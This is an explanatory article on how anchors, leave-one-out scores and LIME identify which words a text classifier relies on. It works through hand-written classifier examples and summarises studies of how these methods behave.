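# Anchors, feature attribution and adversarial examples: three ways to find which words a text classifier relies on

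## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a word?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a probability for each possible label. Companies and researchers use text classifiers to sort news articles by topic, identify what a bank customer wants from a typed message, and mark product reviews as positive or negative. People who depend on such a model often want to know which words produced a particular label. For example, a bank may need to check that its complaints filter reacts to the complaint and not to the customer's name.

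Three families of methods try to find the words a classifier relies on. Anchor methods search for a set of words that is enough to determine the prediction, feature attribution gives each word a share of the prediction, and adversarial examples are small edits to the text that reverse the prediction. The three families use different definitions of what it means for a classifier to rely on a word.

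### From words to label probabilities

Most current classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. The layers of the network then turn the embeddings into hidden states, one for each position. A hidden state, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it, summarizes a token together with its context, so "good" can have different numbers in "not good" and in "very good". In the last step the model multiplies a hidden state by a table of weights and gets a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

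$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If "positive" has a logit of 2 and "negative" a logit of 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

The prediction head is the part of the network that carries out this last step. Developers can put the same transformer to very different uses by swapping the head (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). To build a classifier for one task, they attach a head with one output per label. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) did this in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* with three models from the BERT family, which are fairly small transformers that don't generate text. He added a single linear layer that takes the hidden state summarizing the whole text, then trained the layer and the transformer together on labeled examples.

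A large language model keeps its original head, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To use the model as a classifier, a user writes a prompt containing the text and the permitted labels, then compares the probabilities the model gives to the label words as the next token. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark for classification without task-specific training, presents the task as a multiple-choice question and takes the label with the highest probability.

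The details of this procedure can change the numbers that an explanation has to account for. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, and *TabSHAP* (2026) warns that attributions become unstable if one tracks only one token per label. It adds up the probabilities of all the variants of each label, then rescales the totals to sum to one. Other label words split into several tokens. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), SUPPORTS splits into three, so the label's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Some commercial interfaces show only the five most likely tokens. When a label was not among them, *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) gave it all the probability not assigned to those five, which is an upper bound on the true figure. Valdes Gonzalez notes that many commercial interfaces return a label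 without any comparable probability.

Both kinds of classifier remain in use. On SST-2, a standard collection of phrases from film reviews, Valdes Gonzalez measured an F1 score (an accuracy measure, averaged over the labels) of 94.42 for the trained BERT model and 94.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples in its prompt. On IMDB's longer reviews, the prompted model beat BERT by about three points and RoBERTa, the best of the three trained models there, by less than two. At January 2026 prices, a million SST-2 requests cost about 8 dollars with BERT and about 600 with Claude. Newer language models may well be more accurate, but they would have to be more than 70 times cheaper to compete with BERT on price.

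### Decision boundaries between word sequences

The decision boundary separates inputs that receive one label from inputs that receive another. Textbooks draw it as a line through a cloud of points, but this picture does not apply directly to text, because no text lies halfway between "good food" and "bad food".

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, avoid this problem by defining the boundary as a partition, meaning the set of all possible inputs, each with its label. The boundary near a text $x$ is then the set of all texts within some distance of $x$, with their labels. The definition works for any kind of input, as long as we can measure the distance between two inputs. For texts, a simple choice is to count the words we must delete, insert or replace to turn one text into the other. A text lies right next to the boundary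 if changing a single word gives it a different label.

A perturbation is a changed version of a text. Deleting words from a four-word text gives 16 versions, counting the full text and the empty one, and a twenty-word text gives more than a million. Replacing just one word of a twenty-word text with another from a 30,000-word vocabulary gives roughly 600,000 versions. Checking every perturbation is rarely practical with a large model, so most methods sample them or search them selectively, and their results depend partly on which ones they try.

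Gardner and colleagues are concerned with the true boundary, which separates texts that deserve different labels, while an explanation concerns the model's own boundary. The model's label can change when the correct label does not, as in an adversarial example, or stay the same when the correct label changes. Gardner and colleagues propose contrast sets to test for the second case. Experts edit a text so that its correct label changes, then check whether the model's label changes too.

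### Enough, needed, or helpful on average

Calling a word "important" to a prediction can mean two things, as Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. The word may be sufficient for the label, so that the label stays the same as long as the word is kept. Or it may be necessary, so that changing the word changes the label.

Their example is the sentence "I hate women" and a classifier that detects hate speech. In a perfect classifier, "women" should have low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. It should have fairly high necessity, because the sentence is no longer hate speech if "women" is replaced with "oranges". Someone who knows only that "women" was important cannot tell whether the classifier is working properly or flags every sentence about women.

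In the third sense, a classifier relies on a word if its output is higher on average, across many versions of the text, when the word is present than when it is absent. This is close to what most people have in mind when they look at a heat map of a text, and it can differ from both of the other senses. For example, a spam filter that checks only for the words "free" and "prize" might receive the message "free prize". One version of the filter flags messages that contain either word, and another flags only messages that contain both.

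| The filter flags messages with | Is "free" enough? | Does the label change without "free"? | Average effect of "free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" or "prize" | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| "free" and "prize" | No | Yes | 1/2 |

The last column counts a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, and averages the effect of adding "free" when "prize" is absent and when it is present. Adding "free" changes the result only when "prize" is absent for the "or" filter, and only when "prize" is present for the "and" filter. The average is one half for both filters, even though their answers to the other two questions are reversed.

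Balkır and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency for words that name social groups, using openly hateful sentences, and compared the scores with the classifiers' mistakes on non-hateful ones. They expected high sufficiency to go with false alarms on neutral sentences that mention a group, such as "I live with two [members of the group]", and low necessity to go with false alarms on abuse aimed at something other than a protected group, such as cauliflower. They report that the two scores did correspond to different kinds of false positive, which a single importance score would not have distinguished.

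A word is seldom strictly necessary or sufficient for a real classifier's label, so researchers measure both properties as probabilities. Balkır and colleagues blank out groups of words, have a language model fill the gaps with neutral text, and count how often the label changes. They always blank out the word in question when measuring necessity and always keep it when measuring sufficiency. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity in a similar way, by allowing only one feature to change and counting how often the label changes as a result.

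*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) instead defines a word's sufficiency as the probability that a text has the label given that it contains the word, and its necessity as the probability that a text contains the word given that it has the label. The paper likens the pair to precision and recall. These definitions don't involve removing words, so they can lead to a different conclusion. Suppose nearly every message that contains "prize" also contains "free". Then "free" occurs in almost every message that the "or" filter flags, so it counts as highly necessary, even though the filter still flags "free prize" after "free" is deleted.

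Whether the chosen words are "enough" also depends on which other texts count. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) study the strictest version, in which every text that contains the chosen words must receive the same label. They prove that such an explanation exists for every text only if no text is part of another text with a different label. Ordinary language easily breaks this condition. "Great" is positive but "not great" is negative, so for the one-word review "great", even the entire review is not enough. They found that 21 percent of the texts in SST-2 are contained in another text with the opposite label, though that figure is inflated because SST-2 includes sentence fragments alongside the full sentences.

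A weaker requirement is that the label should stay the same when one deletes other words from the original text and adds nothing. Weinbauer and colleagues show that an explanation of this kind always exists but may be worthless. Neither spam filter flags the message "hello there", whatever one deletes from it, so an empty set of words meets the requirement.

### One prediction or the whole model

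"It flags messages that contain 'free' or 'prize'" is a global explanation because it covers everything the filter will ever do. A local explanation covers one prediction. Nobody can write down a comparable global rule for a transformer with billions of parameters, and most explanation methods for text are local. They are also mostly post hoc, meaning that they examine a finished model from outside its normal operation. Showing that "free" was enough to flag one message does not establish that it would be enough in a very different message.

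Local methods differ in the access they need. Some only submit perturbations to the model and record the output. The method of Balkır and colleagues needs only the predicted labels, so it can be applied to a commercial model behind an interface. Other methods need access to the inside of the model because they use gradients, which measure how fast a logit changes when the numbers in a word's embedding change slightly.

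Each approach has a weakness, according to Madsen and colleagues. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, but people usually want to know what happens when a whole word is removed. The gradient predicts that effect only if the model behaves almost linearly between the two inputs. Querying measures the larger change directly, but a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case the output may reflect the unusual input more than the role of the missing word.

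### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

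They therefore argue that human judgment cannot establish faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model. Better performance by users does not establish it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model works. They also expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

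*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several tests of reliance. One tests whether the selected words are "enough" by keeping only those words and measuring how far the model's score for the label drops, where a small drop is good. Another tests whether they are "needed" by deleting them, where a large drop is good. For the "or" filter and the message "free prize", the explanation "free" gets a perfect result on the first test and the worst possible result on the second. The paper proves that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies what it should establish about the model. This seems right, because we can't check a list of words without knowing which sense of reliance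 is meant.

### A classifier with a known rule

Disputes about a large model are hard to settle because nobody knows the right answer. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, therefore tried explanation methods on classifiers whose rules they had written themselves. One of these returns "positive" if the text contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". Otherwise it returns "negative":

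$$f(x) = \text{positive if } (\textit{not} \in x \text{ and } \textit{bad} \in x) \text{ or } \textit{good} \in x$$

Word order, capitals and punctuation don't affect the classifier's output. It returns only a label, with no probability, and has no embeddings, so only methods that query the model apply to it directly.

The rule is a crude guide to sentiment. It labels "not good" as positive, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that, even if it looks odd. Adding words never turns a positive text negative, so any words that are enough for a positive label are still enough when the text gets longer. Adding words can turn a negative text positive, though, as when "good" is added to "bad food".

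The classifier returns "positive" for the text "Not bad, good food", but readers could disagree about which of the four words it relies on. One might pick "good", which satisfies the rule alone. Another might add "not" and "bad", because together they also satisfy it. A third might look for the fewest words that would have to change to get "negative". All of these readers know the complete rule, so more information about the classifier would not settle their disagreement.

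## How does an anchor find words that are enough to fix a prediction?

An anchor is a set of words from a text that, when kept in place, always or almost always keeps the classifier's label the same even if the rest of the text changes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018). It needs only the labels a model returns, so it also works on the hand-written rule for "good", "not" and "bad". It produces a rule and doesn't score individual words. Researchers still widely use it as a baseline when they test attribution methods, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

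### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues' main example is the review "This movie is not bad", which a neural network labels positive. Suppose the candidate anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". The method generates many perturbations that keep both words and replace some of the others with similar words. It then counts how many of these versions the network still labels positive. That share is the precision of the candidate. For a text $x$, a classifier $f$ and a set of words $A$,

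$$\text{prec}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x)\big) \quad \text{with } z \text{ drawn from } D(\cdot \mid A),$$

where $D(\cdot \mid A)$ is the perturbation distribution limited to versions that contain every word in $A$. Ribeiro and colleagues use a threshold of 0.95, so "not" and "bad" form an anchor if at least 95 percent of these versions are positive.

Anchors meet a much looser requirement than the strict sufficiency that Weinbauer and colleagues studied, in which every text containing the words must get the same label. An anchor can have exceptions, and only perturbations of the text being explained count. The result therefore depends on how the method draws those perturbations.

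An anchor made of the whole text always has a precision of 1, but it is of little use because it applies only to texts that contain all of those words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore prefer the anchor with the largest coverage, which they define as the probability that a perturbation drawn without restrictions contains the anchor. Adding a word to an anchor can never raise its coverage, because every perturbation that contains the longer anchor also contains the shorter one.

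The full problem is then

$$\max_A \ \text{cov}(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\text{prec}(A) \ge 0.95\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The constraint contains a second probability because the method only estimates precision from a sample. Computing it exactly would mean running the model on every perturbation, which isn't feasible for a large model. A mediocre set of words might get a lucky sample, and $\delta$ limits how often that may happen. With the inventors' value of 0.05, the method should be 95 percent sure that the label stays the same in at least 95 percent of perturbations.

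Even a word that always fixes the label must be tested on a fair number of samples before it passes. A word with a true precision of exactly 0.95 would keep the label unchanged through 58 perturbations in a row slightly more than 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a precision of 0.95 or less with 95 percent confidence therefore takes 59 successes in a row, and a procedure that checks its results repeatedly as it samples needs more.

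Anchors can reveal behavior that few people would guess from the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a photograph of a dog to a system that answers questions about pictures. When asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", the system answered "dog", and the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

### The search for an anchor

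The method can't test every possible set of words, so it starts with an empty set and adds one word at a time. In the first round, each word of the text is a candidate. In later rounds, each candidate is a set kept from the previous round plus one more word.

Finding the candidates with the highest precision takes the most computation in each round, because every sample requires a call to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate corresponds to a machine, and its precision corresponds to the payout rate. For each play, the method draws one perturbation that keeps the candidate's words. The result is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes.

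They use an existing bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB, which works as follows:

1. For each candidate, compute an estimated precision along with a lower and an upper bound on the true precision. The bounds move closer together as samples accumulate.
2. Pick the candidate with the highest estimate. From the remaining candidates, pick the one with the highest upper bound, since this is the rival most likely to be better.
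3. Draw one more perturbation for each of the two and update their bounds.
4. Stop when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Weak candidates receive few samples, because their upper bounds soon fall below those of the others. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the winner's precision is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. The original anchors paper sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, which is fairly generous, as a candidate with a precision of 0.88 could beat one with 0.97. The winner must still meet the precision threshold of 0.95 to count as an anchor. If the threshold lies between the winner's two bounds, the method keeps sampling until both bounds are on the same side of it.

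A search that keeps only the best set of words in each round cannot undo a bad early choice. It also ignores coverage and returns the first anchor it finds. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps the ten best sets in each round and extends all of them. When a set passes the precision test, it replaces the best anchor so far if its coverage is larger. The method also discards any candidate that doesn't exceed the best anchor's coverage, since adding words cannot increase coverage. The search always ends, because the full text qualifies as an anchor if nothing shorter does. In 2018, each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

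Alibi, a popular open-source library of explanation methods, doesn't use all of these settings by default. It keeps only one set per round and stops at the first one that passes, according to its documentation page, Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text*. The default tolerance is 0.15 and the default $\delta$ is 0.1. A user who changes nothing therefore gets the simpler search, with 90 percent confidence instead of 95.

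*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) criticizes Anchors because it doesn't guarantee that its rules are correct or as short as possible. The paper proposes using formal logic to prove that no input satisfying a rule can receive a different label. Both criticisms are accurate, since an anchor tolerates exceptions and the search can miss a shorter anchor. However, the paper illustrates Anchors with a classifier that identifies flowers from four measurements, where a rule can hold without exception. Weinbauer and colleagues found that this strict requirement is much harder to meet in ordinary language.

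### The anchor for "Not bad, good food"

The hand-written classifier, which looks for "good" or for both "not" and "bad", is simple enough that we can calculate every precision exactly. Suppose a perturbation keeps each free word with probability 1/2 and deletes it otherwise.

With no words fixed, "good" survives half the time, and the label is then positive. In the other half of cases, the label is positive only if "not" and "bad" both survive, which has a probability of 1/4. The precision is therefore

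$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4} = 0.625.$$

If we fix "not", the second route to a positive label needs only "bad" to survive, so the precision rises to $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = 0.75$. Fixing "good" instead raises it to 1.

| Fixed words | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 1 |
| "food" | 0.625 | 1/2 |
| "not" | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| "bad" | 0.75 | 1/2 |
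| "good" | 1 | 1/2 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 1/4 |

In the first round, "good" is the only single word that passes the threshold of 0.95. It has a coverage of 1/2, while any pair of words has a coverage of only 1/4, so the search discards all the pairs and stops. The anchor is "good", and the method never tests "not" and "bad" together.

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) prove that an exhaustive search always selects "good" when a text satisfies both parts of this rule. They also ran the standard software 100 times on each of four reviews, using classifiers that gave a positive label if either of two conditions was met. The software selected the shorter condition in every run.

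"Good" is enough for a positive label, but the classifier would return the same label without it, and the anchor doesn't show that another set of words is also enough. Sometimes the choice between sufficient sets is arbitrary. For the spam filter that flags messages containing "free" or "prize", each word alone has a precision of 1 and both have the same coverage, so either could be the anchor for "free prize".

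### Shorter instead of wider

Lopardo and colleagues found that the default settings of the inventors' released code, as of February 2023, differ from the published method in two ways. The code replaces free words with the placeholder "UNK", each with probability 1/2, whereas the 2018 paper describes replacing them with similar words. It also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the largest coverage.

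The second change has a practical reason. Lopardo and colleagues measure coverage as the share of documents in a collection that contain the anchor, and someone explaining one prediction may not have such a collection. Short anchors usually cover more documents than long ones, but a single rare word can occur in fewer reviews than a pair of common words.

To prove what the code should return, Lopardo and colleagues define an idealized version that checks every non-empty set of words. It keeps the sets with precision of at least 0.95, narrows these to the shortest, then to those with the highest precision, and picks one at random if several remain. They compared its results with those of the real code on five types of classifier, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two sets share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, two four-word sets that share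 three words score 0.6.

The two versions agreed perfectly on simple rules and decision trees. For the other three classifiers, the average overlap was between 0.87 and 0.93 on short restaurant reviews and between 0.68 and 0.75 on Yelp reviews, which are about twelve times as long. The idealized version is therefore a good guide to what the code does on short texts, but a rougher one on long texts.

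The idealized version never puts a word in an anchor if the classifier doesn't depend on it, because removing the word would give a shorter set with the same precision. The real code sometimes does, which could mislead users. Lopardo and colleagues built a linear classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero and ran the code 100 times on one text. They found "indie" in four of the ten most frequent anchors, and they suspect that the approximate search is the only cause.

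### Which words a linear model's anchors contain

A linear classifier adds up a contribution from each word and returns "positive" if the total is above zero. Lopardo and colleagues study linear classifiers that represent a text by TF-IDF, a traditional scheme that multiplies the number of times a word occurs by its inverse document frequency. This second number is larger for words that few documents contain. If $\lambda_j$ is the model's coefficient for word $j$, $v_j$ its inverse document frequency and $m_j$ the number of times it occurs, the label is positive when

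$$\lambda_0 + \sum_j \lambda_j v_j m_j > 0.$$

Each occurrence of a word therefore adds $\lambda_j v_j$ to the total. For example, suppose "great" adds 4, "nice" adds 2 and "slow" subtracts 3, with $\lambda_0 = 0$. A review containing all three words has a total of 3 and is positive. If each word is kept with probability 1/2, five of the eight possible versions are positive, which gives a precision of 0.625. Fixing "slow" lowers the precision to 0.5, fixing "nice" raises it to 0.75, and fixing "great" raises it to 1, so "great" is the anchor.

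The general argument is similar. When a text has many words, the total across its perturbations approximately follows a bell curve, and the precision is the share of the curve above zero. Fixing an occurrence that adds $\lambda_j v_j$ shifts the center of the curve up by half that amount, because the occurrence is now always present instead of half the time. It also narrows the curve, because one fewer occurrence varies at random. Both effects are strongest for the word with the largest $\lambda_j v_j$.

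Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on $\lambda_0$, an exhaustive search based on this approximation takes the words in order of $\lambda_j v_j$ until the precision reaches the threshold. Words with negative coefficients never enter the anchor. This suits a method that looks for sufficient words, but it leaves out all the evidence against the label. For example, a reader who sees only the anchor "great" would not learn that "slow" nearly canceled it.

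To check the result, they trained linear (logistic) models on three collections of reviews and ran the standard code ten times on each text that the models labeled positive. They then compared each anchor with an equally long list of the words with the largest $\lambda_j v_j$.

They also tried neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. A network has no fixed coefficient for each word, so they used the gradient of its output with respect to the word's TF-IDF value, which treats the network as roughly linear near a given text. The table gives the average overlap for the linear model and the 10-layer network, both for all positive predictions and for those where the model's probability was below 0.85 or 0.75.

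| Model | Reviews | All | Below 0.85 | Below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Linear | Yelp | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Linear | IMDB | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 10-layer network | Restaurants | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 10-layer network | Yelp | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 10-layer network | IMDB | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Across all predictions, the overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.68 for the 3-layer network and from 0.60 to 0.73 for the 20-layer one. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the pattern holds for any classifier with gradients. If so, one could predict an anchor from the gradient without running the search. The evidence supports this only for fairly small networks that receive word counts as input. The result may not hold for transformers, which also respond to word order and context.

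### Why confident predictions have arbitrary anchors

Anchors usually overlap less with the expected words when predictions the model is confident about are included. On Yelp reviews, the overlap score for the linear model's anchors was 0.80 for uncertain predictions but 0.35 for all predictions.

A confident prediction survives the loss of many words, so nearly any set of words has a precision above 0.95, including sets that contribute little or nothing to the prediction. The idealized search would still pick the set with the highest precision, but the standard code omits that step. In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a shorter companion paper, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau note that the code was never designed to return the best anchor and effectively chooses at random among those that pass the threshold.

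We can reproduce this with the running example by repeating "good" until it occurs five times. A perturbation is now negative only if all five copies disappear, which has a probability of 1/32, and at least one of "not" and "bad" disappears too, which has a probability of 3/4. The precision with no words fixed is

$$1 - \frac{1}{32} \cdot \frac{3}{4} \approx 0.977.$$

Fixing "food" leaves the precision at 0.977, so "food" qualifies as a one-word anchor even though the classifier never checks for it. The rule "texts with 'food' are positive" holds for nearly all the perturbations but not in general.

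This is a problem for anyone who uses anchors to audit a model, because the predictions people most want to understand are often the confident ones. Running the code several times on the same text is a simple precaution, and an anchor that changes from run to run is not very reliable. Not every text is affected. With the 10-layer network, the overlap score did not vary across ten runs for half of the restaurant reviews.

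### How repetition removes a word from an anchor

Repetition can also remove an essential word from an anchor. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that returns "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor consists of both words, as expected.

Now suppose "very" occurs $m$ times and "good" occurs once. The code replaces each occurrence independently. If we fix only "good", the label changes only when all $m$ copies of "very" disappear, so the precision is

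$$\text{prec}(\{\textit{good}\}) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^m}.$$

With four copies, this is $1 - 1/16 = 0.9375$, below the threshold, so the anchor still needs "very". With five copies, it is $1 - 1/32 \approx 0.969$, and "good" passes alone. Since the code looks for the shortest anchor, "very" drops out. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this by running the standard code 100 times on each version of the text. In most runs, "very" disappeared from the anchor once they added the fifth copy.

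The classifier still requires "very", so anyone who took the anchor as a general rule would wrongly expect "The food is good" to be classified as positive. A higher threshold only raises the number of copies at which this problem appears. At 0.99, the word drops out of the anchor at seven copies, because $1 - 1/128$ is about 0.992 while $1 - 1/64$ is about 0.984.

The anchor meets the definition, because "good" preserves the label in 97 percent of perturbations. But these perturbations almost never remove all five copies of "very". A word is unlikely to appear five times in a one-line review, but function words such as "not" and "the" often do in a long one.

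### Long anchors and conflicting anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues note that an anchor can become very specific when the input lies near the decision boundary, because almost any change to it then changes the label. In their example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave one man a probability of 0.57, and his anchor listed nine of the twelve facts in his record, including his age group, education and marital status. Such an anchor shows little more than that the prediction was close, and it applies to very few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation, which gives each feature a weight, may be more useful in such cases.

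Anchors work best on texts at a moderate distance from the classifier's decision boundary. An anchor includes most of the text if the text is close to the boundary, and may include words that don't matter if it is far away.

Two anchors with different labels can also apply to the same text. For the network in the "not bad" example, Ribeiro and colleagues report that "not" and "bad" anchor a positive label while "not" and "good" anchor a negative one. A review that says "not bad, but not good either" contains both anchors, so at least one of them must be wrong about the network's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely because every anchor has high precision, and they recommend that users investigate any that occur and perhaps raise the threshold. But an anchor's precision covers only perturbations of the text the anchor came from, so high precision protects against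 conflicts less than it seems to.

The hand-written classifier shows how easily this can happen. It labels "bad food" negative, and deleting words from it never changes the label to positive. "Food" alone therefore has a precision of 1 and can be the anchor for the negative label. "Good" is the anchor for the positive label of "Not bad, good food". The text "good food" contains both anchors, and the classifier labels it positive.

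Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally how much one can learn about a model from an explanation of a single prediction. They start with all models of a given type that make the same prediction, then rule out those with a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less complex as a group, meaning less able to fit random labels.

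They prove that, by this standard, anchors are informative about decision trees of small depth but not about trees of unlimited size. The proofs concern tables of numbers, so they don't directly cover text, but they fit the pattern in the examples above. Learning that "good" is enough narrows down the possible rules considerably if we already know that the classifier checks for only a few words, but it tells us little about how the classifier treats other texts if the classifier could be almost anything.

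### Anchors for language models

The search typically calls the model thousands of times, which is a serious obstacle for large language models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured an average of 513 seconds to find one anchor for Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, classifying the sentiment of short film reviews. The same search took 32 seconds for a random forest, a much smaller type of classifier.

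One method saves time by reusing partial results from earlier searches. While it searches for an anchor, it stores a partial set of words whose precision has reached 0.8. For a similar text, it retrieves the stored set and swaps each word for the closest match in the new text. In one example, "best" explains the prediction for a positive review, and "nice" is the matching word in another text. The ordinary search then continues from the adapted set, adding words until the precision reaches 0.95.

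This reduced the average time for Llama 3 to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87 percent. For Gemma 2, a smaller language model, the time fell from 270 to 59 seconds on SST-2 and from 259 to 89 seconds on a collection of news articles. Other recent variants change what goes into the rule, not the speed of the search. Yu and colleagues mention ConLUX (2024), which builds explanations from recognizable concepts instead of individual words.

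The faster search produces somewhat worse anchors. For Llama 3, the average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 words, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored sets that don't fully suit the new text, so the search has to add more words. Some words in the final anchor may therefore be there because they resemble words that mattered in a different review. The precision guarantee was also weak in these experiments, because Yu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.6, which by their definition requires only 40 percent confidence that an anchor reaches the threshold.

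## How does feature attribution divide a prediction among words?

Feature attribution gives each word in a text a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. A positive number means the word pushed the output toward the label, and a negative number means it pushed the output away. The anchor for "Not bad, good food" is "good", which gives no information about the other three words. An attribution scores all four words, though some scores may be zero.

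Many attribution methods aim for scores that add up to the prediction. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, write this requirement as

$$\sum_i w_i = m(x) - m(b).$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's output for the text, $w_i$ is the score of word $i$, and $b$ is the baseline, an input that carries no information. The output is usually a probability or a logit. The hand-written classifier returns only a label, so we count "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0. With the empty text as the baseline, the scores for "Not bad, good food" should add up to 1.

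### Removing one word at a time

The simplest method deletes a word and measures how much the output drops. The leave-one-out score of word $i$ is

$$m(x) - m(x \text{ without } i).$$

If a classifier gives "good food" a 0.9 probability of being positive and "food" a 0.5 probability, the leave-one-out score of "good" is 0.4. Scoring every word in a text of $n$ words takes only $n+1$ calls to the model.

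For "Not bad, good food", every leave-one-out score is zero. Removing any one word leaves either "good" or both "not" and "bad" in the text, which is enough to keep the label positive. The scores add up to 0 instead of 1, so they don't account for the classifier's prediction.

Leave-one-out tests only texts with one word deleted, and here they all keep the original label. Changing the label takes two deletions, since removing "good" and "not" leaves "bad food", which is negative. The zeros correctly show that no single word is necessary for the label, but they don't show what the label depends on. Probabilities may be more informative, because the probability can fall even when the label stays the same. That doesn't help if the remaining words keep the probability close to 1.

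### LIME fits a linear model to perturbed texts

LIME deletes several words at a time and looks for a simple pattern in the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, two years before they published Anchors. The method approximates the classifier near one text with a linear model $g$, which has one weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words that are present. It chooses the weights that minimize

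$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The sum runs over perturbations $z$ of the text $x$. $D$ is the distance between the two texts. Perturbations closer to the original count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly their weight falls as $D$ grows.

Lopardo and Garreau describe the usual procedure for text:

1. Choose how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely.
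2. Pick that many words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
3. Repeat this to get about 1,000 perturbations, and record the classifier's output for each.
4. Fit the weighted linear model to the results.

Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words in an explanation. They first select words with Lasso, a form of regression that reduces weak coefficients to zero, then fit weights for the selected words only.

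A simplified version can be calculated by hand. Suppose each word of "Not bad, good food" stays with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and every perturbation counts equally. A word's weight is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. The average with the word equals its precision as an anchor, which is 1 for "good", 0.75 for "not" or "bad" and 0.625 for "food". The average without the word is 0.25 for "good", 0.5 for "not" or "bad" and 0.625 for "food". "Good" therefore gets a weight of 0.75, "not" and "bad" get 0.25 each, and "food" gets zero.

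These weights add up to 1.25, although the classifier's output for the full text is 1. No linear model can reproduce the rule exactly, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" and "bad" are both in the text. The best linear model accounts for 73 percent of the variation in the output.

LIME's own sampling changes the weights slightly because it first draws the number of words to delete, so the deletions aren't independent. With that sampling, but with every perturbation still counted equally, "good" gets 0.77, "not" and "bad" get 0.27 each, and "food" gets 0.07. "Food" tends to be present when the other words are, so the linear model attributes a little of their effect to it, even though the classifier never uses it.

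The weighting also changes the numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which is $1 - \sqrt{k/d}$ when a perturbation keeps $k$ of $d$ distinct words. Keeping three of the four words gives a distance of 0.13, and keeping one gives 0.5. Perturbations that keep most of the text therefore have the most influence. Lopardo and Garreau found the same overall pattern when they ran the standard software on this rule. "Good" had the highest weight, "not" and "bad" had equal positive weights, and the other words had negligible weights.

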